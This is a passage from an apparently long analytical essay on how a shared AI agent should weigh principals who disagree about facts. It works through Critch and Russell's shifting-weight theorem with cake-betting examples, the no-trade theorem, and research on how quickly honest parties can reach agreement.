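The five-cake example shows roughly when a losing party would want to leave. Suppose the first cake is red and Bob, who still expects the remaining cakes to be green, can cancel the policy and have them halved. He values the four halves at 80 but expects about 97 from staying, because he thinks he will soon win back what he has lost. If the second cake is also red, he expects only 38 from staying and 60 from leaving. He still expects the remaining cakes to be green, but he no longer expects green to catch up soon enough.

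Bob can't solve this by proposing an amendment, because the robot's plan for the remaining cakes is still Pareto optimal by the beliefs that he and Alice now hold. Any change that helps him will look worse to Alice, so he can only leave or threaten to leave.

If Bob is free to leave, the policy was worth less to Alice from the start. She believes there is an 81% chance that the first two cakes will be red. She would then expect the last three to be worth about 90 to her if Bob stays, but only 60 if he leaves. Critch and Russell briefly acknowledge this problem when they suggest that making the implicit bets explicit could lead to more successful negotiations, provided the parties remain willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled.

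Whether the parties keep to their agreement depends on what happens if one of them tries to leave. A court can hold a company to a contract it regrets, but two governments that share a powerful AI system may have no court above them. The government that is losing influence over the system might try to shut it down or build its own, in which case sharing the system would only have delayed the conflict it was meant to prevent.

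### Critch's objection to his own theorem

In his interview with Filan, Critch said of the shifting-weight rule, "I don't think that's how you should do things". He regards the theorem as describing what the principals will get if they insist on ex ante Pareto optimality, and as partly a negative result. He mainly objects that the rule penalises people for being mistaken. Someone with false beliefs about what the machine will see may agree to a policy because of those beliefs, and then lose influence over it because they were false.

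Critch uses the interview itself as an example. Suppose he agrees to it because he assumes that the recording software respects people's privacy, while Filan knows that it doesn't. Both like the plan at first, but Critch then discovers that the company has recorded his neighbours, and he wouldn't have taken part if he had known. With a shared AI system, he could lose a bet like this at every time step. When Filan asked how the research might do harm, Critch imagined people adopting the formula because it looked great to all of them, and some of them then getting "really screwed over".

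This example doesn't quite fit the theorem. Filan knows something that Critch doesn't, and Critch would change his mind if he heard it, so they are not in a belief equilibrium. Bob, by contrast, knows that Alice puts red at 90%, has thought about her reasons, and remains unconvinced. If he loses, he can't complain that anyone withheld information from him, but he can still object that losing nearly all influence is too severe a penalty for an honest mistake.

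Critch studies Pareto optimal policies despite this because he wants people to cooperate. Each party has some alternative to signing, and a mediator may not know how good it is. If a plan could be made better for one party without making it worse for the other, leaving it unimproved needlessly risks losing that party's signature. Suppose Alice and Bob could each get something worth 22 elsewhere. Both would reject an even split of a cake, worth 20 to each, but would accept a bet that each values at 27. Critch thinks the theorem shows a trade-off between cooperation and fairness, and he would like fairness added as a constraint.

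In the cake example, with Alice and Bob's forecasts, every Pareto optimal policy leaves one of them with nothing for at least one colour of cake. If they insist on always splitting the cake equally, each gives up 7 units of expected utility. One of the NIPS reviewers doubted that human principals would insist on Pareto optimality, since people often seem to prefer a fair arrangement to an optimal one that favours somebody else. This is plausible, but the objection applies more clearly to a policy that favours Alice from the start than to an even bet that she later wins.

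Filan replied to Critch that some lasting institutions already reward people for knowing more. In the stock market, the better-informed party to a trade has the advantage, and the market hasn't collapsed. Critch answered that some people have revolted against it, citing Occupy Wall Street. He worried about a world where a small minority can afford the best predictions and uses them to acquire most of everything else. Filan pointed out that someone who knows nothing about individual companies can buy an index fund, which holds a share of the whole market.

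A principal can do something similar by submitting the average of both forecasts instead of their own. If Alice submits 50% for red instead of 90%, and Bob honestly submits 10%, the robot gives her the whole cake when it is red and half when it is green. But this benefits even a principal who has no doubts. The table shows what Alice and Bob would expect from one cake, given equal starting weights and their real beliefs.

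| | Bob submits his real forecast | Bob submits 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice submits her real forecast | Alice 27, Bob 27 | Alice 18, Bob 29 |
| Alice submits 50% | Alice 29, Bob 18 | Alice 20, Bob 20 |

Alice and Bob each do better by submitting 50%, whatever the other does. If both do it, the robot sees no disagreement and halves the cake, which each of them likes less than the honest bet, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. In this example, the principals don't have an interest in supplying a model that predicts well, though another NIPS reviewer thought they would and that the rule therefore removed the problem of cheating. Alice and Bob can get the honest bet if each knows the other's real forecast and can refuse to sign when the submitted one is different. Common knowledge of beliefs therefore has a practical use here, even though the proof doesn't need it.

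### Agreement for opposite reasons

So far we have assumed that the bet is good for Alice and Bob when they sign, because both prefer it. The duel in Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's paper casts doubt on that. If the two gentlemen agreed on the odds, their expected utilities from fighting would add up to −4 whatever the odds were (1 for the winner and −5 for the loser), so at least one of them would not want to fight.

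Their agreement is an example of what the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called spurious unanimity. Mongin (2017) was written in 1997 and influenced the debate as a manuscript for two decades before it was published. The problem arose from attempts to extend Harsanyi's theorem. As Gilboa and colleagues explain, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, studied a society that must have a single utility function and a single set of probabilities. They found that when its members differ in both tastes and beliefs, society can't respect every unanimous preference unless one member is a dictator.

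One way to handle persistent disagreement is to build a shared agent that respects every unanimous preference of its principals but has no single set of beliefs separate from its goals. Another, from Gilboa and colleagues, keeps a single set of beliefs and weakens the unanimity requirement, so that society has to follow its members only when they compare options whose possible results have probabilities that everyone agrees on. They prove that this weaker requirement holds exactly when society's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs.

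A different kind of shared agent could have separate weights for beliefs and utilities, and Alice and Bob could bargain over each set. Suppose they choose equal weights for both. The robot then starts with a probability of 50% for red. If red cakes keep arriving, its forecasts will move towards Alice's, because updating an average of two models shifts it towards the one that predicts better. But its weights on their utilities will stay equal, and it will go on halving the cakes.

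That seems a better response to a factual mistake, and it would remove much of Critch's complaint. But Alice and Bob both expect less from this robot. Over five cakes, each expects 100 from it and 143 from the one that bets. If either has an alternative worth 120, they will not agree to share the robot that never bets.

Even Gilboa and colleagues' weaker requirement could bind society to a preference that people would drop if they pooled what they knew. This can happen when people agree on a probability only because each has a different piece of the evidence, as Alice and Bob did with their 50% for the matching coins. *Bayesian social aggregation* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) describes this problem, which Mongin and Pivato called "complementary ignorance". The objection doesn't apply to principals who have already shared all their evidence.

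Some parties may be unable to give exact probabilities. One government might say only that the risk of a serious attack is between 5% and 20%, so it holds a set of priors instead of one. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that a counterpart of the Pareto principle can conflict with respect for people's tastes even when everyone has the same set of priors. The difficulty can therefore remain even after the parties stop disagreeing about facts.

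### Two tests of the cake bet

Economists have proposed ways to tell a bet from an exchange that helps both sides. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, start from the premise that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong. If Alice swaps her tea for Bob's coffee because their tastes differ, both benefit. If they trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may well be wrong. Their criterion requires that everyone prefer the new option and that there be a single belief that would justify the preference for all of them if they shared it.

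The cake bet fails this test. Let q be a shared probability for red. Alice would expect 30q from the bet and 20 from an even split, so she would need q to be at least 2/3. Bob would expect 30(1 − q) from the bet, so he would need q to be at most 1/3, and no value of q satisfies both conditions.

Some policies that depend on the cake's colour pass the test. Suppose half a cake is worth only 10 to each of them, perhaps because it is too little to feed their guests. Alice then needs q to be at least 1/3 and Bob needs it to be at most 2/3, so a shared belief of 50% satisfies both. They would both accept a coin toss for the whole cake, and the colour can replace the coin. The test therefore rules out the original bet because that bet relies on their disagreement, not because the robot treats red and green cakes differently.

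A second test is to add up their utilities and check whether the comparison depends on anyone's forecast. With equal weights, the bet produces a total of 30, since one person gets a whole cake and the other gets nothing. An even split produces 40. Neither total depends on whether the cake is red or green, so an outsider who knows nothing about the cake can say that splitting it produces more. Economists have used similar reasoning to argue for restrictions on speculative trading.

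This test can give an answer without settling who is right about the facts, but unlike the no-betting test, it requires comparing Alice's utility with Bob's. The result also depends on the weights. If Alice's weight is 80%, the bet scores 24 when the cake is red and 6 when it is green, while an even split scores 20 either way. An outsider would then need an opinion about the colour to choose between them.

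The bet can also waste resources, and neither total includes that waste. Suppose the kitchen is dark, so the robot needs a lamp to see the cake's colour. An even split doesn't require a lamp. But the bet raises each principal's expected utility from 20 to 27, so each would agree to give up as much as 7 units of utility for a lamp, although neither cares what colour the cake is. A shared agent that follows the shifting-weight rule could likewise spend time and money finding out things that matter only because its principals disagree about them.

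### What consent can justify

These tests show that Alice and Bob's agreement is poor evidence that the bet benefits them both, but not that anyone should stop it. Gilboa and colleagues likewise don't argue that the duel shouldn't take place.

Someone who defends the bet can therefore accept the results of both tests and argue that they are irrelevant. People act on their beliefs as well as their tastes, so respecting their choices includes respecting their beliefs. A person who opens a restaurant may be far too confident, but we usually think the decision is hers. Alice and Bob may each understand the bet, know that the other disagrees, and still want to go ahead. If an outsider then overrides them because one of them must be mistaken, perhaps without knowing which, the outsider is treating both as unfit to decide.

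This is a good defence of a bet over one cake, because the bet affects nobody else, Alice and Bob have heard each other's reasons, and the loser will get another chance tomorrow. Forbidding the robot to bet may also achieve little, because they could let it halve the cake and privately agree that whoever guessed the wrong colour will give their half to the other.

Consent is a weaker justification for a policy that runs for years, because people who accept a single bet may not realise how quickly a series of them can remove their influence. Bob might happily bet one cake on green without noticing that, if Alice is right, he should expect almost nothing from five such bets. Before signing, he could be shown what the robot would do if Alice's forecasts proved correct. If he still wanted to sign, his consent would be informed.

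The defence is even weaker when the principals decide on behalf of others. Two governments that share a powerful AI system would be staking their citizens' influence over it on forecasts that some of those citizens will reject. Critch told Filan that he hopes people will not lock the future into an arrangement that disenfranchises huge numbers of people or value systems. The system could give almost no weight to the interests of a child born ten years after the treaty because of a forecast her government's officials made when they signed it.

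## What breaks when the disagreement does not persist

In the five-cake example, Bob loses because a forecast he heard, considered and rejected turns out to be right. Principals who sign before they reach a belief equilibrium can instead lose because of evidence the other side already had. Critch lists this among the theorem's limitations, since Alice may well know that Bob has observed things she hasn't.

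### The cake with private evidence

Suppose Alice and Bob share a prior of 50%, and each gets a tip from a different neighbour. Each neighbour is right nine times in ten, and their mistakes are independent. Alice's neighbour says red and Bob's says green, so Alice's probability of red rises to 90% and Bob's falls to 10%. With equal starting weights, they sign the original cake bet, which each of them values at 27.

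If the neighbours had told each other what they knew, both would have returned to 50%. At that probability the bet is worth 15 to each of them, less than half a cake, which is worth 20. An outsider who had spoken to both could have told them this before the robot lifted the lid.

One principal can lose much more than the other if the neighbours aren't equally reliable. Suppose Alice's neighbour is right 99 times in 100 and Bob's is right 9 times in 10. Alice's neighbour's report multiplies the odds for red by 99 and Bob's divides them by 9, so the pooled odds are 11 to 1, a probability of 11/12. The policy is then worth 27.5 to Alice and 2.5 to Bob, who expected 27 when he signed.

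A designer who receives only the forecasts can't tell whether a bet makes sense. In every row of this table, Alice submits 90% and Bob submits 10%, but the rows differ in how much of the gap comes from their priors and how much from their private signals. The signals point in opposite directions, and Alice and Bob would both interpret them in the same way.

| Alice's and Bob's priors for red | Accuracy of each private signal | Forecasts after sharing | Worth of the bet to each |
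|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | No signals | 90% and 10% | 27 |
| 75% and 25% | 75% | 75% and 25% | 22.5 |
| 60% and 40% | About 86% | 60% and 40% | 18 |
| 50% and 50% | 90% | 50% and 50% | 15 |

Halving the cake is worth 20 in every row. In the second row, the bet is still worthwhile by both principals' beliefs, but less valuable than they thought. In the third row, their priors really differ, but by too little to justify a bet.

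### What a willing partner reveals

Alice's 27 is an average over two cases.

| What Bob's neighbour said | How likely Alice thinks this is | Probability of red in that case | Worth of the bet to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 82% | 98.8% | 29.6 |
| Green | 18% | 50% | 15 |

The first case contributes 24.3 of the 27. But in that case Bob would also assign 90% to red, so he would value the bet at 3 and refuse it. The bet can take effect only in the second case, when it is worth 15 to Alice. If the robot halves the cake whenever either of them refuses, then signing is worth 0.82 × 20 + 0.18 × 15 = 19.1 to Alice, and refusing is worth 20. She should refuse, and by the same calculation so should Bob.

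When Alice's neighbour is right 99 times in 100, Bob's consent shouldn't worry her. Even after she infers from it that Bob's neighbour said green, she values the bet at 27.5. Bob, however, can infer from her consent that her neighbour said red, so he should withdraw.

Collecting the forecasts in secret does not prevent these inferences, because the principals still read the policy. If Alice and Bob had both submitted 90%, the robot would halve every cake. But if Alice submits 90% and the designer then shows her a policy that gives her the red cakes and Bob the green ones, she can work out that Bob's forecast was below 45%, which in this example means his neighbour said green.

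All this assumes that Alice expects Bob to think before he signs. If she believes there is more than about an 11% chance that he will sign regardless of what his neighbour said, she is again better off signing. Two governments that each consider the other's negotiators slightly careless could therefore both sign a bet that is bad for both.

### The no-trade theorem

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved a general version of this result, which economists call the no-trade theorem. Their traders begin with some arrangement, then receive private information, and may agree to change the arrangement. The theorem has four premises:

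1. The traders are risk-averse, or at least do not enjoy risk.
2. By the traders' prior beliefs, the starting arrangement is Pareto optimal among those that depend on the relevant facts and not on private signals about them. For Alice and Bob, the relevant fact is the colour of the cake.
3. The traders' beliefs are *concordant*, meaning they agree on how likely each signal would be if the facts were known.
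4. When they come to trade, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that each trader finds it at least as good as no trade.

Every trader is therefore indifferent between trading and not trading. If all of them strictly dislike risk, they don't trade. Halving the cake is a suitable starting arrangement because, at a shared prior of 50%, no policy is better for one party without being worse for the other.

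The proof resembles Aumann's. Let M again be the smallest set of states that Alice and Bob publicly know contains the true state, and suppose they openly want to trade. Then Alice wants the trade in each of her groups inside M, so she would also want it if she knew only that the true state was in M. The same is true of Bob.

Before either had any evidence, both would have liked a plan to make this trade if M occurs and otherwise leave things alone. The plan may depend on private signals, but since they agree on how the signals relate to the colour, they can replace it with its average for each colour. People who don't enjoy risk won't object to the averaging. The averaged plan depends only on colour and improves on the starting arrangement for at least one of them without harming the other, which contradicts the second premise.

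A shorter argument works for the cake example. Alice's and Bob's utilities add up to at most 40, whatever the robot does. If they openly expected more than 20 each, their common prior would have to give the total an expected value above 40, which is impossible.

The fourth premise is essential. Milgrom and Stokey show this with an example in which each trader knows the other would accept, but both are making a mistake. In a version with cakes, a baker picks one of twenty cakes at random from five shelves. If the cake is red, Bob pays Alice £1, and if it is green, she pays him £1.

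| Shelf | Red cakes | Green cakes | What Alice can tell | What Bob can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | Shelf 1 or 2 | Shelf 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Shelf 1 or 2 | Shelf 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Shelf 3 or 4 | Shelf 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | Shelf 3 or 4 | Shelf 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | Shelf 5 | Shelf 4 or 5 |

The cake comes from shelf 3. Alice knows it is from shelf 3 or 4, where four of the six cakes are red, so she likes the bet. Bob knows it is from shelf 2 or 3, where four of the six are green, so he likes it too. Alice then reasons that Bob would think green more likely than red whether the cake is from shelf 3 or 4, so she expects him to accept and learns nothing when he does.

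Alice has stopped reasoning too early. Bob would refuse if the cake came from shelf 1, where most are red. So if Alice had known only that the cake was from shelf 1 or 2, she would have inferred from Bob's acceptance that it was from shelf 2, where most are green, and she would have refused. By the same reasoning, Alice would refuse at shelf 5, so Bob would refuse if he knew only that the cake was from shelf 4 or 5. Both would therefore accept only at shelf 3. Half of the cakes there are red, so neither can expect to gain, and even a slight dislike of risk would make both refuse.

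Talking can have the same effect as this chain of reasoning. According to *Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982), if two people share a prior and have common knowledge of each other's information partitions, discussing whether a proposed bet is acceptable reveals enough to make it unacceptable.

### Bets that survive the discussion

The third premise is weaker than a common prior. Alice and Bob can disagree about how likely the cake is to be red, provided they have already made whatever bets that disagreement supports. Suppose 90% and 10% really are their priors, and they have signed the original bet. If they later hear private tips and agree on how reliable the tips are, they won't both openly want any amendment.

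Parties who disagree only about how to read the evidence can still want to bet. In an example from *Trade and Information* (Morris 2009), Alice and Bob consider two states equally likely, and only Alice will receive a signal. She thinks the signal is right three times in four, and he thinks two times in three. They agree that she will predict the state, and that he will pay her $24 if she is right and she will pay him $60 if she is wrong. Alice expects to gain $3 and Bob expects to gain $4 (Morris's slides say $2, apparently an arithmetic slip). Each already knows what the other thinks of the signal, so discussing the bet would not deter either of them.

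Morris worked out which differences in priors lead to trade under various conditions in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information* (1994). In *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (2020), he says he took his basic result to show that such differences do not always lead to trade. Fewer of them do if people must also have a reason to report their private signals honestly. *Disagreement, Information, and Trade* reaches the compatible conclusion that the direction of zero-sum trades follows people's disagreements and not their private information.

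Hidden information can also prevent worthwhile bets. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, Morris considers two people with different priors who may each know something the other doesn't. Each will bet on either side if the odds are favourable enough, but neither will bet over a range of odds in between. Principals who suspect each other of withholding evidence may therefore turn down a policy they would have liked if they had shared their evidence.

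The obvious objection to the no-trade theorem is that people trade on their opinions all the time. Morris argues in the 2009 slides that financial markets have too much trade to explain without differences in belief, and concludes that models of those markets should drop the common prior. But heavy trading could also mean that people fail to ask why someone wants to take the other side. If the principals of a shared agent have different priors, they may have good reason to bet with each other. If they share a prior and merely fail to ask that question, betting is a mistake they are likely to make.

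### What fails

Suppose Alice and Bob do make the mistake and sign the bet without mentioning their neighbours. Four things go wrong.

1. *The policy is optimal only by beliefs that they would give up.* It is Pareto optimal at 90% and 10%, but not at the 50% that both would reach by comparing notes.
2. *The shifting weights add a gamble that neither wants.* For any shared probability short of certainty, some policy that ignores the colour is better for both. At 11/12, for example, the robot could give Alice the whole cake with a probability of 80% and otherwise halve it. She would expect 28 and Bob 4, compared with 27.5 and 2.5 from the bet. Even the principal whom the bet favours would do better without it.
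3. *The better informed principal gains at the other's expense.* Compared with an even split, the bet at 11/12 is worth 7.5 more to Alice and 17.5 less to Bob. She doesn't have to lie to get this advantage, only to keep quiet about what her neighbour said and how reliable he is.
4. *The parties have a reason to reopen the deal.* If they compare notes before the robot lifts the lid, both will want to replace the bet, whether they end up at 50% or at 11/12. Once the lid is off, the winner has no reason to agree to a change. But a system that guards a network for years always has more observations ahead of it, so the question can come up again at any time.

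Reopening is a general problem for agreements between people with private information. In *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, Holmstrom and Myerson (1983) give an example of a decision rule that is efficient given people's incentives, but that everyone involved might still vote to reject. They call a rule *durable* if it can resist such a rejection, and prove that efficient durable rules exist. But principals can't rely on the shifting-weight rule to find one, because it takes their forecasts as given and ignores what they would learn from each other's votes.

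### What survives

The shared-agent theorem still holds mathematically, since it shows only that the bet is Pareto optimal when judged by the forecasts Alice and Bob submitted.

The fixed-weight rule also still holds, and it applies once pooled evidence has given the principals the same beliefs. With equal weights, the robot halves the cake whether their shared probability is 50% or 11/12. At 11/12 the evidence still favours red, but having a less reliable neighbour no longer reduces Bob's share, and he gets 20 instead of the 2.5 the bet offered him.

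They would have chosen the same policy if they had signed before either neighbour spoke. With a common prior of 50% and equal weights, they would have told the robot to halve the cake. By Milgrom and Stokey's theorem, private tips that arrived later could not have led both of them to openly prefer another policy. One of them might still have wanted to change the policy after hearing a tip, but asking for the change would have made the other suspicious.

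### Learning from the machine and from each other

The machine's learning does not correct the mistake over time. The shifting-weight rule does update each principal's beliefs on everything the machine observes, but the theorem already accounts for this. When Alice signs, she knows that the machine will see more cakes and revise her forecasts as she would have done herself.

A shifting-weight policy doesn't account for what Alice would learn from Bob, and the robot's observations are no substitute. Suppose a bakery makes either 90% red cakes or 90% green cakes, and Alice and Bob initially consider these equally likely. Each then asks a neighbour who is right nine times in ten. Alice's neighbour says mostly red and Bob's says mostly green, so Alice now assigns a 90% probability to mostly red and Bob assigns it 10%. Without discussing this, they sign a shifting-weight policy with equal starting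 weights. The bakery in fact makes mostly red cakes, and the robot divides one each day.

Alice's probability that the first day's cake would be red was 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and Bob's was 18%. If the cake is red, her weight becomes about 4.6 times his, and she gets the whole cake. As more cakes arrive, the robot updates both sets of beliefs, and soon both are almost certain that the bakery makes mostly red cakes. Alice's and Bob's forecasts are then nearly the same, so their weights stop changing. But her weight is already about nine times his, so she gets every cake, whatever its colour.

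If Alice and Bob had first told each other what their neighbours said, both would have been at 50%. They would have made identical forecasts every day, and the robot would have halved every cake. The robot's observations eventually correct Bob's belief about the bakery either way. But if he never hears what Alice's neighbour said, he permanently loses influence because his own neighbour happened to be wrong.

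Bob also can't fix this by listening to Alice after he has signed. If she mentions her neighbour on the second day, his own opinion changes, but the robot keeps using the beliefs he submitted. In the model, only the robot's observations can update a principal's beliefs, so her remark affects the policy only if the robot hears it too.

### Disagreements that the agent could mediate

This helps to explain why Critch and Russell's footnote requires that the agent be unable to mediate the disagreement. Suppose the robot with one cake to divide can telephone both neighbours before it acts, so that their reports are among its observations. Alice knows that her neighbour said red, and she gave an 18% chance to Bob's neighbour saying green. Bob knows that his neighbour said green, and he gave an 18% chance to Alice's neighbour saying red. They therefore gave this pair of reports the same probability,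 and their weights stay equal. The robot updates both forecasts to 50%, so the colour of the cake doesn't shift the weights either, and the robot halves the cake.

The robot could therefore mediate the disagreement between 90% and 10%. It would have been wrong to treat the disagreement as fixed and program the robot to bet on the colour without making the calls.

The calls protect Alice and Bob from the bad bet, but both still expect too much from the policy. Before the robot picks up the telephone, Alice thinks there is an 82% chance that both neighbours said red. Bob has ruled this out because he knows what his neighbour said, so the policy gives Alice the whole cake in that case. Bob, in turn, is hoping that both neighbours said green. Each of them values the policy at 28.2 but gets 20.

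The condition on mediation should cover only evidence that either principal already has, or doubts about the other's reasoning. If it covered any observation that would end the disagreement, the theorem would not apply even to its own example, because Alice and Bob will agree about the colour of the cake as soon as the robot lifts the lid. When they simply have different priors, the robot has no such evidence to follow up and no errors to point out.

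Principals may not need to reveal their evidence while they bargain if someone can check it later. *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2020) studies negotiations in which private information becomes public or verifiable by the time the parties carry out their agreement. The terms can then depend on that information even though one side did not have it when they signed. Alice and Bob are in this position if their robot can telephone the neighbours. Two governments sharing a network guard may not be, because a government whose forecast comes from a secret source may refuse to let the guard check it. The guard would then have only that government's word for what the source said.

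## Helping the parties reach common knowledge before they sign

Alice and Bob could avoid many of these problems by sharing what they know before they sign. Critch suggests that one party could sell its evidence to the other, or that both could look for a pair of beliefs that neither would want to change. Computer scientists have also worked out how long an honest conversation must last before two people nearly agree.

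### Paying for evidence

Alice might offer Bob some of her weight in return for his evidence, because better beliefs would help her get more from the weight she kept.

Suppose the robot runs one errand a day, and Alice and Bob have agreed to take turns. On Alice's days it fetches a parcel worth 30 to her. The parcel is at one of two depots, and the robot has time to visit only one. Alice thinks the two depots are equally likely, while Bob sees the delivery list every morning, which shows where the parcel is. Each of her days is worth 15 without the list and 30 with it, so she could give up half her days in exchange for the list and be no worse off. If Bob shares the list and she keeps one day in three, she averages 10 a day instead of 7.5, and Bob has the robot two days in three instead of one in two.

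It isn't enough for Bob to submit his forecasts to the robot, because a robot that follows the shifting-weight rule values Alice's prospects by her own beliefs and would go on guessing on her behalf. Each visit that showed where the parcel was would also halve her weight relative to Bob's, because he is certain of something to which she gives even odds.

Alice and Bob will find it hard to agree on what she should give him for the list, because she can't judge its value until she has seen it, and then she no longer needs to give him anything. She could promise Bob an extra day whenever the parcel is where he said, but someone who had never seen the list would earn that day half the time by guessing. If she also takes a day from him whenever he is wrong, a guesser gains nothing on average.

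This trade works because Alice knows she is ignorant. But people who are confident and wrong tend to undervalue the evidence that would correct them, as Bob does in the lopsided cake bet. Alice's neighbour, the more reliable of the two, has said red, and Bob's has said green. If Bob hasn't asked himself why Alice wants to bet, he thinks there is only an 11% chance that her neighbour said red. Learning that she did would save him 17.5 units, because he would refuse the bet, but at 11% odds he would pay at most about 1.9 units to find out. Alice would lose at least 7.5 units by telling him, so she won't sell him the information.

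Critch told Filan that he would like to see mechanisms that let the institutions governing powerful AI systems share what they know until they all have the same information. Institutions that knew more at first might get a small benefit, or sell what they knew. But a small benefit would not persuade Alice to share what she knows in this case.

### Looking for a stable pair of beliefs

Critch's other idea relies on response functions, which state each principal's belief in terms of the other's. In the earlier example, where Alice and Bob each average their own starting forecast with the other's final one, their final probabilities for red, *a* and *b*, satisfy

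a = (90% + b)/2 and b = (10% + a)/2

The solution is the pair found earlier, about 63% and 37%, which is too close for a bet.

This result depends on how stubborn Alice and Bob are. If each puts weight *s* on their own starting forecast, their final forecasts differ by 80 × s/(2 − s) percentage points. At s = 50% the gap is about 27 points. Once *s* is above about 59%, the gap exceeds 33 points and the robot bets. Alice and Bob may not know how stubborn they are, and either could lie about it.

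In this example, a party benefits from seeming open-minded. If Alice never moves from 90% while Bob still averages, he ends at 50%, and the robot halves a red cake but gives Bob the whole of a green one. Alice then expects 18 by her own forecast, but she would have got 20 if she had claimed to be as flexible as Bob.

If each response function is continuous (has no sudden jumps), a fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one stable pair. There may be several, and if Alice and Bob adopt each other's final opinion, any shared probability is stable. Which one they share doesn't matter in the cake example, because a robot with equal weights halves the cake regardless. But two governments with a network guard would need to choose, because the guard will watch the banks if they settle on a 90% chance that the next attack will hit banks, and the power stations if they settle on 10%.

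Neither averaging nor deferring follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose Alice and Bob are ideal Bayesians who have different priors, know each other's priors, and agree on how to read the evidence. Once they have shared everything, her odds for red will be 81 times his. So her response function multiplies his final odds by 81, and his divides hers by 81. Every pair of forecasts whose odds have that ratio is stable, including 90% with 10% and 99% with 55%. They need the evidence itself to find out which pair is right. The method can therefore pick out a single answer for people who use a rule of thumb, but not for these ideal Bayesians.

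### How long the conversation must last

Alice and Bob could instead take turns announcing their forecasts. Earlier work had shown that this eventually leads to agreement if they share a prior, but the conversation might have been impossibly long. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson at first suspected that this was why honest people disagree, but his 2005 paper *The Complexity of Agreement* showed that the length of the conversation isn't the reason.

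Two people with a common prior need to exchange at most 1/(δε²) messages to have at least a 1 − δ chance of bringing their probabilities within ε of each other, however much evidence each has. For example, they need at most 64 messages for a 75% chance of coming within 25 percentage points. Aaronson remarks that the world would be remarkably different if any two people could do this about global warming in an hour.

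The proof tracks the average square of their estimates over everything that might be true according to the common prior. When Alice announces her estimate and Bob updates on it,

average of (Bob's new estimate)² = average of (Alice's estimate)² + average of (the difference)²

As long as the parties are more than ε apart with probability at least δ, the last term is at least δε², so every message raises the total by at least that much. The average square of a probability can't exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

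The messages can also be very short. Aaronson imagines a third person, Charlie, who shares the prior and hears the whole conversation but has no private evidence. Alice and Bob can both work out Charlie's estimate, so each only has to say whether their own is well above, well below, or close to it. The number of messages still doesn't depend on how much evidence they have, although the bound Aaronson proves is about 3,000 times larger.

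All this assumes that Alice and Bob report honestly, reason as Bayesians and share a prior. Another of Aaronson's examples shows how strong these assumptions are. Bob says there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90%. Under the assumptions, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, since he will combine whatever led her to 90% with what he already knows. A negotiator who expects the other side to move only from 5% to 10% doesn't believe all the assumptions hold.

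The computations are also a problem. Aaronson gives a procedure that lets people with limited computing power imitate the conversation of perfect Bayesians, but its running time grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), and he concedes that it isn't practical. Near-agreement may also not last, since in unusual cases the next message causes a sharp disagreement.

### Replacing the common prior with a track record

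Aaronson's result also doesn't settle when the estimate that people agree on is roughly correct, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) make progress on this in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*. They study two parties, such as a doctor and a machine-learning model, who discuss a new case each day, such as a patient, and learn the outcome at the end of the day.

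Collina and colleagues replace the assumption of a common prior with a requirement that each party's forecasts be *calibrated*, even among only the days when the other party had just given a particular answer. For example, if the doctor says 40% on some days and the model replies 70%, the outcome must occur on 70% of those days. This requirement is much easier to meet than full Bayesian reasoning, and Collina and colleagues give an efficient way to make any predictive model approximately meet it.

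If both parties are calibrated in this way, over a long enough series of days they meet Aaronson's bound on all but a fraction δ of the days. Their final forecasts are also more accurate than either party's initial forecasts.

Alice and Bob could not keep disagreeing about the cakes under this condition. If every day she told him the chance of a red cake was 90% and he told her it was 10%, red cakes would have to come up 90% of the time for her to be calibrated and 10% of the time for him to be.

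The parties can also just tell each other which action they recommend. They stop when each thinks the other's recommendation is within ε of the best available, with utility measured from 0 to 1. This takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds. The table compares the bounds when both ε and δ are 10%.

| What the parties exchange | Do they need a common prior? | How they must reason | Most messages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
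| Exact estimates | Yes | As Bayesians | 1,000 |
| "High", "medium" or "low" | Yes | As Bayesians | About 3 million |
| Calibrated estimates | No | With calibration, over many cases | 1,000 |
| Recommended actions | No | With calibration, over many cases | 100 |

The last row applies less well to a shared agent, because the doctor and the model both search for the best action according to the doctor's utility. Alice and Bob could agree completely about the cake's colour and still recommend different actions.

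Calibration also requires a long series of cases with known outcomes. Two governments may have such a record for routine alarms, but not for the first major attack on their power stations. For a single conversation, Collina and colleagues return to assuming that the parties are Bayesians with a shared prior.

Parties can also be calibrated without sharing their evidence. In the matching-coins example, Alice and Bob are perfectly calibrated when they say 50% every time, although together they could always know the answer. The follow-up work *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) studies a condition for pooling information through agreement, and shows that it holds when the parties' predictions are suitably bounded weighted sums of what they observe. The coins don't fit this pattern, because no weighted sum of the two results shows whether they match.

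*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) also drops the common prior, though the agents must know each other's information partitions. Any guarantee of agreement without a common prior must require more than Bayes' rule, since Alice and Bob can share all their evidence, update correctly and still have odds that differ by a factor of 81. The published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), covers groups of humans and AI systems that must approximately agree on multiple objectives. Nayebi proves that with enough agents or objectives, no amount of computing power or rationality can avoid the overhead of reaching agreement. Agreement is therefore much easier for two principals with one question to settle than for forty states with a hundred.

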